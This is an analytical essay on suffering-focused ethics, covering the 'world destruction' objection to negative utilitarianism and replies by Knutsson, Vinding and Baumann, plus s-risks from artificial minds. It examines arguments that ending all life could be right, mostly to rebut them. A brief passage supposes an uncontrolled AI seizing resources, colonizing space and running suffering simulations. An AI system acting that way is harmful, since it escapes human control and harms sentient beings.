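# The Center for Reducing Suffering on human extinction and worst-case futures

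## The objection that minimizing suffering means ending the world, 1955 to 2019

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. People who hold such a view may also care about happiness, justice or art. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is a think tank that develops these views and studies how to act on them over the long term. For some seventy years, philosophers have raised the same objection to the strictest of them. They argue that if only suffering matters, and only living beings suffer, then the best outcome is the end of all life, and a consistent believer ought to help bring it about.

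The objection conflates a claim about value, that an empty world (one with no sentient beings) would be better than ours, with a claim about action, that someone should try to bring such a world about. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second. How much to spend on extinction-risk reduction is a further question. This is work to make human extinction less likely, as distinct from work to improve the future if humanity survives, and a person can decline to fund it without wishing anybody dead.

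Critics usually raise this objection against negative utilitarianism, which seeks to minimize suffering and gives no weight to happiness. Its rival, classical utilitarianism, counts both. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, defines both views as tests of single acts. Here P is all the positive well-being that results from an act, and N is all the negative well-being. On negative utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if no other available act results in a smaller N. On classical utilitarianism, which Knutsson calls traditional, an act is right if and only if no other available act results in a greater P − N.

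"The end of the world" is also ambiguous. Human extinction would leave wild animals behind, perhaps in greater numbers. Knutsson notes that even if every sentient being on Earth died, creatures that suffer could evolve again. An s-risk, by contrast, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, compares it with existential risk, Nick Bostrom's term for the risk of an outcome that destroys intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruins its prospects. Uncontrolled AI could be both kinds of risk, but an empty universe is only an existential risk, and a flourishing civilization whose computers run "suffering subroutines", parts of a program that themselves suffer, is arguably only an s-risk.

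### From Hedenius to Ord

The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius published the objection in 1955, in the essay collection *Fyra dygder* ("Four Virtues"), as a problem for his own views. He had long held that moral philosophy could not be a doctrine of morals, but as that conviction weakened, Petersson (2009) explains, he began to publish moral arguments. Hedenius was a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results alone. He was also a pessimist who thought that some evils, such as a child being slowly tormented to death, are so great that no good elsewhere can make up for them. He called this the norm of the weight of evil. Combined with consequentialism, it seemed to imply that one ought to blow up the world. He found this absurd and began to doubt consequentialism, though he remained a pessimist.

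Knutsson (2019) translated these passages for an interview with the philosopher Lars Bergström, who had debated the matter with Hedenius in the 1970s. Bergström replied in 1978 that pessimism gives us no duty to annihilate humanity, because we can still make a future with more good than evil in it, and should do that instead. Hedenius asked what "can" meant. In the interview, Bergström conceded that many people acting together could make the future good but Hedenius alone could not, so the terrible conclusion still followed from Hedenius's own principles.

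R. N. Smart made the objection in English in 1958, in *Negative Utilitarianism*, a reply to Karl Popper. Popper had proposed replacing the greatest happiness of the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If the ruler doesn't use it, people now alive will certainly suffer to some extent before they die naturally. Using it would prevent that suffering and add none, so on Popper's formula the ruler has a duty to use it. Yet we would call the ruler wicked, and a classical utilitarian can explain why by pointing to the happiness that would be lost. Smart applied the same reasoning to individual murders. A painless killing would spare the victim years of toothache and illness, and a state could license such killings so long as they did not upset society.

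Popper had listed two other principles besides reducing suffering, which were to tolerate the tolerant and to resist tyranny. Smart did not think they answered the objection. He argued that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and there would be no long run after the "benevolent world-exploder" had acted. If Popper insisted that the two principles did not depend on reducing suffering, they would conflict with the duty to minimize it, and anyone who took that duty seriously would put it first.

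Smart's example has a gap, though. The weapon kills humans, and Smart never asks what would happen to wild animals once people were gone, remarking only in passing that the exploder would be the savior of the animals too. If wild animal numbers grew, total suffering might rise, and using the weapon would then be wrong under negative utilitarianism. A weapon that killed all sentient life would avoid this problem, but it would be even further from anything a ruler could own.

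Toby Ord, a philosopher in the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), revived the argument in February 2013 for friends who had started to call themselves negative utilitarians. *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* argues that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means", because this would cause little suffering compared with everyday life. Ord dropped Smart's condition that the weapon be painless, and negative utilitarians began to look like dangerous fanatics.

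Ord distinguished four versions of negative utilitarianism. On the absolute version, only suffering counts. On the lexical version, happiness counts too, but no amount of it outweighs any suffering. On the threshold version, no amount of happiness outweighs suffering beyond some large amount. The weak version gives suffering more weight than happiness. The destruction argument is strongest against the absolute and lexical versions, since a weak negative utilitarian who finds enough happiness in the world has a reason to preserve it.

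Most of Ord's essay consists of other objections. One is that the absolute version of negative utilitarianism implies nothing is lost when a blissful utopia without suffering declines to a life of muzak and potatoes. Ord also argued that people who think the average human life is worse than nothing must regard their mother's death as a great benefit to her, however much those around her grieve.

Critics have disputed two of Ord's historical claims. Ord wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) replied with a list of academics who had held it or something close to it, including Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who placed themselves in "the negative utilitarian family". Arrhenius and Bykvist also endorse the destruction argument against the strict form, which shows how narrow the argument's target is.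 Ord also reported that Popper, in answer to Smart, had called his own principle a mere rule of thumb for public policy. Magnus Vinding disputes that reading in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, since Popper described his principles as the most important ones of humanitarian ethics. Vinding's more useful point is that one can give suffering special weight and also hold values that rule out destroying the world, so the objection does not apply to suffering-focused ethics as such.

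### Knutsson's five arguments

Simon Knutsson wrote the fullest reply while at Stockholm University. Knutsson (2017) is the first public draft, and the journal *Inquiry* published the finished paper in 2019. He is not neutral, since he works part-time on texts for the Center for Reducing Suffering's website, according to its *Team* page.

People who use the destruction argument usually prefer another consequentialist theory, most often classical utilitarianism, and Knutsson asks whether that theory fares any better. In 1984 Dale Jamieson had already described a "replacement argument", in which a classical utilitarian seems unable to object to painlessly killing everyone if equally happy people take their place. Philosophers largely forgot this argument but kept citing the one against negative utilitarianism. Knutsson collects five such "elimination arguments" from earlier writers.

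| Argument | Situation | Theory that makes the killing right |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth | Negative |
| Paradise with Suffering | The world is a paradise, but a little suffering, perhaps mild and brief, lies ahead | Negative |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | If life continues, the future will hold more negative than positive well-being | Classical |
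| Suboptimal Earth | Someone can kill everyone and put in their place new beings, such as sentient machines, with a greater sum of well-being | Classical |
| Suboptimal Paradise | The world is a paradise with no suffering, and someone can kill everyone and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total | Classical |

Suboptimal Paradise is the most damaging case for the theory. Suppose, for illustration, that the paradise would hold 1,000 units of happiness and no suffering if left alone, and that the replacements would enjoy 1,001. Suppose too that the killing is painless and that the newcomers cannot be created while sparing the people already there. Then P − N is 1,000 if the paradise survives and 1,001 if it is replaced. The theory counts the happiness that the dead would have had, but the newcomers' happiness outweighs that loss. The theory therefore requires killing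 everyone for a gain of one part in a thousand.

That undercuts Smart's explanation of why the ruler is wicked. Smart appealed to the happiness in the lives destroyed, but replacement supplies happiness too. The case is also a problem for negative utilitarianism, because N is zero whether the inhabitants live or die. The theory therefore permits the killing, though it does not require it.

### Three replies, tried on both theories

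Utilitarians have standard replies to objections based on less extreme cases, such as a doctor who kills one patient to give her organs to five others. Knutsson considers whether three of these replies also work when the case is killing everyone.

A classical utilitarian may say that classical utilitarianism recommends killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson objects that nobody has explained how to count situations, and that in some of them only classical utilitarianism recommends the killing. Suppose the present population has 100 units of positive well-being and 60 of suffering, and a much larger population that could replace it would have 1,000 and 500. Positive well-being minus suffering would rise from 40 to 500, so classical utilitarianism makes the killing right. Suffering would also rise, from 60 to 500, so negative utilitarianism forbids it.

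A negative utilitarian can add that the end of the existing world would be no great loss. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lifetime welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. Both put caged laying hens near the bottom, at −8 and −7. They disagreed widely about chickens raised for meat, giving them 3 and −8. This gap shows how uncertain such ratings are, and Knutsson describes them as judgment calls.

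He relies more on the difference between killing to prevent harm and killing to create something good. Most of us accept putting down an injured animal, or a police officer shooting someone who is about to commit murder, but killing people to make room for happier ones seems far worse. The contrast is real, but his examples don't cover the case he needs, which is killing billions who threaten nobody and want to go on living. The injured animal is killed to end its own pain, and the person the officer shoots is the threat.

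Knutsson also denies that positive well-being exists, and holds that what we call pleasure is the absence of trouble. Teo Ajantaival calls such views minimalist, meaning that one outcome can be better than another only by containing fewer bad things, not by containing more independent goods. If Knutsson is right, P is always zero and the two theories recommend the same acts, but that doesn't make Elimination any easier to accept.

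Another reply is that killing everyone would never be the best act in real life, even if it would be in the thought experiments. Both kinds of utilitarian have strong tactical reasons to compromise with people who want to live. For the negative utilitarian, human extinction might also make things worse, by leaving more wild animals in pain with nobody to help them, or by making room for other civilizations that would cause more suffering than we would. But extinction would also stop humans from spreading suffering beyond Earth.

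Knutsson also considers the means, and thinks most imagined ways of killing everyone would probably fail. He cites the essayist Brian Tomasik's view that the most likely cause of human extinction is artificial general intelligence, AI with at least human-level ability across many areas. Such a system might expand into space and create vastly more sentient beings. A negative utilitarian should dread that outcome, while a classical utilitarian who trusted the system's values might welcome it. Knutsson guesses that killing everyone is about equally likely to become optimal under either theory. He does not claim to have settled this, and leaves the burden of proof with anyone who thinks negative utilitarianism is more dangerous.

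The last reply is indirect utilitarianism. On this view, the utilitarian test still determines which acts are right, but people should absorb ordinary moral rules rather than apply the test case by case, because people who do so usually bring about better results. A person of good character would then never kill everyone. Knutsson finds this unsatisfactory for both theories, because the killing would still be right whenever it had the best results. It might even be best for some people, such as a president or a dictator, to be ready to break the rules when the stakes are enormous. Only a true side-constraint, a rule against certain acts that holds even when breaking it would seem to produce a better result, would exclude the killing, and neither theory contains one.

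### What parity is worth

If Knutsson is right at every step, someone choosing between the two utilitarianisms should not let the destruction argument decide the matter. At least one later critic, Johan Gustafsson, agrees. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* quotes him as granting that objections with a counterpart on the other side "have little force" in comparing the theories. He looks for new objections instead. Vinding has also relied on Knutsson's result. But parity doesn't make either theory's verdict acceptable. A reader who finds both verdicts monstrous can reject both theories, much as Hedenius came to doubt his own.

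Some utilitarians accept the verdict. Richard Ngo (2019), in *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, put Suboptimal Earth to readers of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, and several said they would rather give up the intuition than the theory. Carl Shulman, who is sympathetic to consequentialism but not a utilitarian, rejected the replacement outright. He appealed to moral uncertainty, the fact that we have to act without knowing which moral view is correct, and thought that carrying out the replacement would take extreme certainty in one theory. He added that utilitarians gain more from trade with people of other values than from conflict, and so should commit in advance to not doing such things.

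Knutsson asked about a dictator who had made no such commitment and was too powerful to need anyone's cooperation. Shulman answered that everyone else has reason to keep such a person from power, and that this holds "even more strongly for negative utilitarianism". Under that theory, no life has intrinsic good, however much the person living it values it, so the theory conflicts more deeply with what nearly everyone wants.

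Knutsson replied briefly, referring to his paper, repeating that negative utilitarianism is no worse off than classical utilitarianism in scenarios about killing everyone, and offering to discuss the matter in a separate thread. This leaves Shulman's point largely unanswered. In the paper, Knutsson compares what the two theories imply in described situations, whereas Shulman was asking how much other people have to fear from those who hold them. A classical utilitarian wants most happy lives to continue until something better can replace them, while a strict negative utilitarian has only indirect, though possibly strong, reasons to want that. Knutsson does give part of an answer in the paper, where he argues that negative utilitarians should cooperate and promote what others value when they would give up little by doing so. But showing that the two theories are on a par does not settle how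 strong these reasons are in practice.

Magnus Vinding, a writer on ethics with a mathematics degree, and Tobias Baumann, a former quantitative trader who had done research on cooperative AI, founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) in 2020, according to the EA Forum's entry on the organization (Pablo and Leo, 2020). CRS describes its mission as reducing severe suffering, taking all sentient beings into account. Its *About us* page says its main priority is to prevent s-risks in cooperation with people who hold other values.

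## Vinding's case against seeking extinction, 2015 to 2022

Vinding answered the world destruction argument in print five years before CRS existed, in *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering: Why negative utilitarians should not aim for extinction* (2015). Anti-natalism is the view that people should not have children. To someone who wants less suffering, it can look like a way to bring about human extinction without killing anyone. Vinding replied that humanity has to engage with the world, not opt out of it, to minimize suffering. Extinction would spare future humans from suffering, but humanity could no longer help the animals that remained.

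Vinding made his case more fully in his book *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020). The book defends the broad claim that reducing suffering deserves special priority in practice, as well as some stricter views that extreme suffering matters more than anything else. The world destruction argument does not undermine the broad claim, because that claim is compatible with a ban on killing. The argument does have some force in theory against the stricter views, as Vinding acknowledges.

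### The button

On the stricter views, pressing a button that ended all sentient life would be right in some hypothetical cases, where life would otherwise continue with the extreme suffering it now contains. Vinding adds that a button that removed the extreme suffering and left everyone alive could be even better, depending on what else has value, which the stricter views leave open. Under strict negative utilitarianism, by contrast, no populated world could be better than an empty one, because an empty world contains no suffering.

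Vinding doubts that the concession is absurd. He asks readers to imagine watching whichever being is suffering most on Earth right now, then asks whether they would press a button to create a world containing such suffering. He argues that people who would hesitate to create that world should also hesitate to call ending it absurd. In a footnote, he acknowledges that declining to create a world differs morally from destroying one. That difference matters more than he allows, because most people find Smart's ruler monstrous for the killing, and nobody dies when a world never comes into existence.

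In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2023) recalls once being a classical utilitarian who found the absence of sentient life tragic. He had reasoned that if death is bad because it cuts off a happy life, then failing to create a happy life must be just as bad. He now thinks death is bad because of the suffering, frustrated wishes and unfinished projects that come with it, none of which affect a person who never exists. So the deaths leading to an empty world would still be bad, even if the empty world itself is not a tragedy.

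The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ*, an anonymous text that Vinding dates to 2015, covers a variant that builds this into the theory by minimizing frustrated preferences instead of suffering. On that variant, extinction is a great evil because so many people strongly want it not to happen. But the theoretical problem returns, because extinction would be right if the frustrated preferences of everyone still to be born added up to something worse.

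### Thinkers who add a duty not to kill

Some thinkers who give suffering priority reject the button. The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld holds that no quantity of bliss could make it acceptable to let one being endure a lifetime of torture. Yet he is "sure that it is wrong to seek the destruction of sentient life", even painlessly. He suggests that thinking the world should never have existed may be very different from thinking it is permissible to destroy the life already in it.

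The philosopher Clark Wolf reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks our main duty regarding welfare is to reduce suffering, but that welfare is not all that matters and a duty not to kill might override the duty to relieve suffering. He also appeals to rights, arguing that policy makers are not entitled to decide whether other people's lives are worth living. Daniel Breyer, a scholar of Buddhism, compares someone who would end suffering by causing extinction to an oncologist, who wants to rid her patients of cancer but has not succeeded if they die.

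Smart had argued against Popper that anyone who took the duty to minimize suffering seriously would put it ahead of other principles. Mayerfeld's position shows that this doesn't follow. A person can rank reducing suffering above any amount of happiness and still rank a ban on killing above reducing suffering. If the ban is absolute, though, it holds however much torture the killing would prevent. This answers the objection for people willing to give up negative utilitarianism, but for everyone else Vinding has to rely on practical arguments.

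### Who would come after us

Vinding discusses Knutsson's point that human extinction could make room for a civilization that causes more suffering than ours. It might come from another planet, or another species on Earth might evolve the ability to build it. Vinding writes that if human civilization can be expected to reduce extreme suffering overall, that is a reason to work to preserve it. He sees the uncertainty about its overall effect on suffering as a strong reason not to try to end it.

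Uncertainty alone does not support that last step. If nobody knows whether humanity's survival will raise or lower suffering, that weakens the case for preserving humanity as much as the case for ending it. Treating the two cases differently requires another reason, for instance that extinction is irreversible while survivors can change course. Even that reason is less clear-cut, because a civilization's spread across many star systems may also be irreversible.

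Vinding (2021), in *Antinatalism and reducing suffering*, borrows the idea of "suspicious convergence" from Gregory Lewis. In Lewis's example, Oliver concludes that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When he learns that Eleanor cares about human welfare instead, he says the opera is best for that too. Vinding argues that it would be just as lucky if the best way to reduce suffering for all sentient beings, including wild animals, were to persuade humans not to have children.

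Vinding then considers the effects of one more or one fewer birth. The philosopher David Benatar, a leading antinatalist, counts the suffering of animals whose habitat people destroy, but not the suffering of the animals that would have been born there. Brian Tomasik thinks it plausible that encouraging people to have fewer children increases suffering for this reason. Vinding treats this as grounds for doubting that antinatalist campaigning is among the best things one can do, not as a complete analysis. He suggests that antinatalists might achieve more by making their case about wild animals, many of which suffer and die soon after birth.

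In the same essay, on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik warns that although humans have plausibly reduced suffering so far by taking over habitat on a planet already full of life, our descendants will increase the number of animals or other sentient beings if they colonize space. The wild-animal argument therefore favors a humanity that stays on Earth but has little bearing on one that colonizes space. Vinding agrees that the long-term effects probably matter most. He argues that the gravest danger is a future that goes terribly wrong, and that working directly to prevent it should be more effective than campaigning against having children.

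### Comparing three futures

Vinding supports this priority by quoting at length from the anonymously written *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ*. The FAQ compares "no future", in which no intelligence from Earth expands into space, with a decent future, in which concern for suffering has some influence alongside other values. It argues that the gap between these two is much smaller than the gap between a decent future and a disastrous one. It concludes that negative utilitarians should join other people in preventing the worst futures instead of trying to prevent space colonization.

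The authors give no figures. Suppose, for illustration, that an empty future contains 0 units of suffering, a decent future contains 1 and a terrible future contains 1,000.

| Change | Expected suffering prevented |
|---|---|
| A certain decent future becomes an empty one | 1 unit |
| One percentage point of probability moves from terrible to decent | 9.99 units |
| One percentage point of probability moves from terrible to empty | 10 units |

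The first two rows support the FAQ. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the terrible future to the decent one prevents about ten times as much suffering as abolishing the decent future. But an empty future would also avoid the terrible one. If the chance of a decent future is 95 percent and the chance of a terrible one is 5 percent, expected suffering is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1,000, or 50.95 units. Guaranteed emptiness would prevent all of it, about five times as much as the one-point shift. Taken by itself, this comparison favors the empty world.

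Nobody can guarantee an empty world. Suppose that an attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and that failure adds a thousandth of a percentage point to the probability of the terrible future. The expected benefit is then about 0.00005 units, and the expected harm is about 0.01 units, or 200 times as large. If success were more likely or failure less harmful, the benefit could exceed the harm. The argument therefore depends on how likely attempts are to fail and how much harm they would do, which can't be determined from the ranking of the three futures.

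Vinding also suspects that a known bias makes emptiness look better than it is. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found in 1997 that people are more eager to help ten individuals out of twenty than ten out of a hundred, even though the number helped is the same. Vinding later restated this proportion bias by comparing ten out of ten with ten out of a hundred. In the illustration, emptying the decent future sounds impressive because it abolishes all of that future's suffering, but this prevents only 1 unit, while making the terrible future a tenth less bad prevents 100. The bias is a good explanation of why someone who pictures the future as more of the same on Earth would favor emptiness. It does not apply to someone who wants emptiness in order to avoid the terrible future, because that person is already comparing absolute amounts of suffering.

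Human extinction could also lead directly to the terrible future. The FAQ argues that an uncontrolled AI that turns everything into paperclips would probably colonize space, and that along the way it might simulate sentient creatures to study evolution or build sentient machines to do its work. This is a reply to negative utilitarians who might be tempted to welcome such an AI because paperclips don't suffer. According to the FAQ, an AI under human control would likely have at least some human concern for suffering, and it could also act against suffering it found elsewhere.

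### Uncertainty and firm rules

Vinding's argument that attempts to cause extinction would backfire is the most important in his reply, because he means it to persuade even people convinced that humanity will make things worse. He argues that an attempt to end all sentient life on Earth would probably fail, and that it would leave the world less stable, cooperative and compassionate and discredit concern for suffering. He supports this with general reasoning about people and politics, and does not estimate how large the damage would be.

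In his chapter on uncertainty, Vinding explains why he nevertheless expects the case for caution to be stronger. Almost any plan to reduce suffering has many considerations for and against it, and one new consideration, or a small change in the weight of an old one, can turn a good plan into a terrible one. People are bad at keeping this in mind. Johnson and colleagues (2019) found that people given two plausible hypotheses ignored the less plausible one when making predictions, even though they had agreed that it deserved some weight. Someone who thought it 60 percent likely that humanity's survival would increase suffering might similarly act as if it were certain.

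Vinding adds that if most people find an action too radical, that is a reason not to take it. They may have noticed something the planner missed, and even if they haven't, they will be less willing to work with the planner afterwards. He guesses that humanity's present values are about 30 degrees away from the goal of reducing suffering, where 180 degrees would be complete opposition to it. If that is roughly right, there is more to lose than to gain from upsetting people. He instead recommends research into how to reduce suffering, which he tentatively ranks among the best things anyone can do.

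The same chapter teaches readers to think in terms of expected value, the size of each result multiplied by its probability. A 1 percent chance of a million dollars is then worth $10,000, twice as much as a 50 percent chance of $10,000. This reasoning can make a reckless gamble look attractive if the prize is big enough. Vinding guards against that with firm principles such as honesty, non-aggression and obedience to reasonably just laws. One reason he gives for them comes from Mayerfeld, who points out that people who treat moral rules as rules of thumb tend to break them whenever it suits their own interests, while sincerely believing that they are minimizing suffering. Vinding also cites psychological studies in which people trusted those who keep to firm rules more than those who calculate case by case.

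Vinding concludes that even a pure minimizer of suffering would probably do best to adopt a side-constraint against trying to destroy the world. His argument rests on the expected results of having this rule, so Knutsson's complaint about indirect utilitarianism applies to it. Destroying the world would still be right on a purely suffering-minimizing view if it really did leave the least suffering, but no one in a position to attempt it could know that it would. Following the rule means distrusting any calculation that seems to favor destruction, which is more useful than calculating again.

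In a footnote in the book, Vinding concedes that on every plausible consequentialist view, some probability must remain that trying to end all sentient life would be best, since the future might be very bad and our means of improving it very poor. Like Knutsson, he expects this probability to differ little between theories. That is doubtful, because for a classical utilitarian, ending all life can be best only if suffering would otherwise outweigh happiness, while for a strict negative utilitarian it is enough that ending all life leaves less suffering, however happy the lost future would have been. Uncertainty and the risk of backfiring may bring both probabilities close to zero, but the strict negative utilitarian's is higher to begin with.

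### Gains from working with others

Vinding gives cooperation its own chapter. Two basketball teams that each have half of a gym can take turns using all of it instead of fighting over the floor, so that both practice properly. Moral disagreements can work the same way. A Republican and a Democrat who each plan to give $1,000 to their own party would largely cancel each other out, so both may prefer to send the $2,000 to a charity they both like. Philosophers call such deals moral trade. Vinding acknowledges that onlookers may conclude that people who make these deals will sell their principles, and may trust them less in future.

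He also draws on the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran computer simulations of a game in which players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to exploit one another. The winning strategy was to cooperate at first, keep cooperating as long as the other player did, and retaliate when the other player defected. When Axelrod allowed for random mistakes, the winning strategy was more forgiving and left about a tenth of defections unpunished.

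These results depend on the players meeting again. Someone who ended all life would never face the other players again, so the games provide no argument against an attempt that is certain to work. They do count against an attempt that might fail, and against becoming known as someone who would try. Every realistic attempt might fail, since negative utilitarians are few and have no weapon that is certain to end all life. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the all-powerful dictator whom Knutsson raised with Shulman.

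In the essay "Why altruists should be cooperative", Vinding applies the point to small movements. He uses "cooperation" to mean both ordinary decency and a readiness to compromise. Two factions that fight for complete victory may each get very little, even though a compromise could have given each 80 percent of what it wanted. Hostility has a further drawback for people who want to prevent s-risks, because the worst of these may well grow out of conflict and hatred. Altruists who provoke others could make the beings they care about targets for revenge. Vinding allows for exceptions, such as when the other side is aggressive, and warns that fear of confrontation can also make people concede too much.

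On Vinding's account, the best way to minimize suffering is through honesty, kindness and compromise. This is conveniently close to ordinary morality, and Lewis's Eleanor might be suspicious. But Vinding gives independent reasons to expect minimizing suffering and ordinary morality to coincide, as Lewis asks in such cases. These reasons are good for people with little power and many neighbors, but they weaken as a person gains power and has less need of other people's goodwill.

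### Moral uncertainty and the question of shelters

Some of the reasons in the *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* apply even to someone who doesn't need anyone's help. Extinction is irreversible, and people may learn something about pleasure and pain that changes their minds about what matters. When many people could each take a drastic step alone, the one who acts is likely to be the one who has most overestimated its benefits, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

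That section also appeals to moral uncertainty. If happiness has value of its own, the loss of the whole future would be so immense that even someone who doubts that it does should take the loss into account. For a negative utilitarian, this argument proves too much, because a small chance that classical utilitarianism is true would also be a reason to fill space with happy beings, at the risk of creating a great deal of suffering. The argument also needs a way to compare what is at stake under different moral theories, and the FAQ acknowledges that the answer depends on how one compares them.

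None of this commits a negative utilitarian to funding extinction-risk reduction in general. The FAQ favors work that also makes the world more stable, above all AI safety. It is much less supportive of shelters that would only help a few people survive a catastrophe. The survivors' descendants might rebuild an advanced civilization with less humane values than ours, because developments such as the Enlightenment may have been partly luck, so from a negative utilitarian point of view building shelters might do more harm than good. Even so, the FAQ advises negative utilitarians to explain this worry to the builders rather than obstruct them, and suggests that the two sides might agree to work on something else they both value. It also acknowledges that if negative utilitarianism became popular, somebody might naively try to destroy the world in its name. It concludes that supporters should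 promote the view only together with the case for cooperation.

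## Baumann's program for preventing the worst futures, 2018 to 2022

Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), a book of about a hundred pages, tries to explain what the worst futures might be and how people alive today could make them less likely. He wrote it mainly for longtermists in the effective altruism movement, who think our actions matter most for their effects on the very long-run future. Baumann thought they had somewhat neglected s-risks.

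The middle of the book discusses whether we should focus on the long-term future, on reducing suffering and on worst-case outcomes. Baumann (2020) had already considered the same three questions in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* and collected objections to each focus.

### Why the worst cases

The argument for focusing on the long-term future is that suffering matters equally whenever it happens, and that far more beings will probably live after us than are alive now. The main objection is that nobody can predictably help those future beings. Later generations can undo what we do, and they may be better placed to solve their own problems. A bigger future also has more people shaping it. If it contains a million times as many beings and decision-makers, each decision-maker's influence may shrink by as much as the stakes grow.

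Baumann grants much of this but doubts that it makes the effort futile. Our generation may have unusual influence because we can affect our successors and they can't affect us. Altruists could also invest money until better opportunities arise, or try to leave civilization in better shape a century or two from now. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*, he pointed to the Enlightenment philosophers who argued for democracy and the rule of law and could reasonably expect to do good. The example is encouraging, though it is also selective, since we remember those philosophers because their ideas won.

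Whether to prioritize reducing suffering is partly a moral question and partly a factual one. Optimists object that future technology will make it easier to get what we want without hurting anyone, and that few people set out to cause harm. Baumann considers this weak evidence about such an uncertain future. Factory farming has grown rapidly in recent decades, and he fears that artificial minds could be the next victims. If the future looks bad enough, even people who give happiness and suffering equal weight should prioritize preventing large-scale harm.

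In a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, Baumann separated the moral question from the factual one using two terms from the researcher David Althaus. The N-ratio is the weight a person gives to suffering relative to happiness, and the E-ratio is the amount of happiness the person expects in the future relative to suffering. Someone who expects 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering will think the future is good if their N-ratio is 10, but not if it is 1,000. Baumann guessed that people disagree about s-risks more for moral reasons than for factual ones. He said s-risks would probably not be a top priority for someone with his factual beliefs and the values of the longtermist philosopher Will MacAskill. The program therefore depends heavily on its moral premise, although this requires only a fairly high N-ratio, not the belief that only suffering counts.

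In the last step, Baumann compares a future without severe suffering, a future with about as much as today, and a future with suffering on an astronomical scale. He argues that the gap between the second and the third is by far the largest, so preventing the third matters most even if it is less likely. The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* makes much the same argument, but its best case is a future in which no intelligence from Earth expands into space, while Baumann's is a civilization that has ended severe suffering through technology and better moral standards. He leaves an empty world out of the comparison, though it would contain equally little suffering.

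The usual objection to this step is that huge stakes can make any remote possibility look urgent. Mat Rozas mostly agrees with Baumann but raises this objection in *Review of the book* (2023). Rozas reports that Baumann puts the probability of an s-risk at one in a thousand or higher. At one in a thousand, a catastrophe with a million units of suffering counts as 1,000 expected units. But a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophe with a million billion units counts as a million, so by this reasoning it should come first. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and Rozas thinks the book overlooks it.

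Baumann had raised this concern in the 2020 essay, where he wrote of a fine line between taking expected values seriously and falling for far-fetched scenarios. He settled on a "moderate, but not an exclusive focus" on worst cases, and endorsed only moderate versions of the other two premises. That is sensible, but it doesn't define which scenarios are too far-fetched. Rozas admits that nobody has a good alternative to expected value that avoids fanaticism, and suggests working on s-risks that are more likely, even if less severe.

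### Kinds of s-risk and what makes them likelier

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by how they would come about. In an incidental s-risk, vast suffering is a by-product of people pursuing some other goal, for instance if a future economy depended on artificial workers that could suffer. An agential s-risk arises when someone, such as a sadistic ruler, wants to cause harm. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent, for example if wild animals suffered on a great many planets. If humans had brought the animals there, the s-risk would be incidental.

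Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, because nobody has found signs of life elsewhere. He also warns that people may be able to describe only a small fraction of the possible scenarios, just as medieval scholars could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb.

One of Rozas's two complaints about the definition of an s-risk is that its threshold is too high, since even industrial animal farming doesn't meet it. Rozas would include any future that may cause substantial suffering. Baumann conceded in the EA Forum session that a threshold hides how much s-risks differ in severity, and he saw no clear solution. Rozas's definition would cover more of what people care about, but it would also blur the distinction between bad futures and the worst ones, and Baumann's last step depends on that distinction.

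The other, more serious complaint is that the definition would count a near-paradise as a very serious s-risk. If a galaxy held enough beings whose lives were wonderful apart from a few minutes of mild discomfort, their total suffering would be astronomical. Preventing s-risks would then start to look like preferring an empty galaxy to a happy one. Rozas considers counting average well-being instead, or the number of lives in which the bad outweighs the good, but finds that these also have unpalatable implications. Baumann could avoid the problem by counting only severe suffering, which he tells readers to prioritize in his 2020 essay.

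Since nobody can list every s-risk, Baumann looked for conditions that would make many of them more likely. In 2019 he wrote *Risk factors for s-risks* for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly on AI. The paper discusses four such conditions: advanced technology, a lack of concern about suffering, political polarization and inadequate security. He guesses that a world with all four would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because healthy parts of a society can make up for the failures of others. For example, if few people care about suffering but politics still produces fair compromises, those few can achieve a lot.

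To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose that widespread concern, fair politics and good security each independently stop nine out of ten catastrophes from dangerous technology. If one safeguard fails, the other two let through one catastrophe in a hundred, but if all three fail, every catastrophe gets through. Real safeguards are not independent, and Baumann gives no such figures, but his reasoning explains why he wants to repair ordinary institutions as well as study exotic dangers.

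### How AI could produce vast suffering

Digital minds are the clearest example of an incidental s-risk. If some computer programs can suffer, their owners could copy them cheaply and in enormous numbers, and the programs would have no political power. Companies might use them as workers. An advanced AI might run detailed simulations of minds to study human psychology or predict its rivals' actions. Animals evolved to learn from pain, so systems that learn from negative rewards might also suffer if they are complex enough.

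Baumann thinks artificial sentience is probably possible in principle, but on the podcast he compared it to an underwater city, which people could build but may never bother to build. He doubted that the language models of the time were sentient, and thought AI was rather unlikely to become sentient within 20 or 30 years if progress was not too rapid. Progress has been very rapid since then, so his forecast is now less reassuring. He also worried that false alarms about chatbots could make people dismiss the whole subject and miss a real case later.

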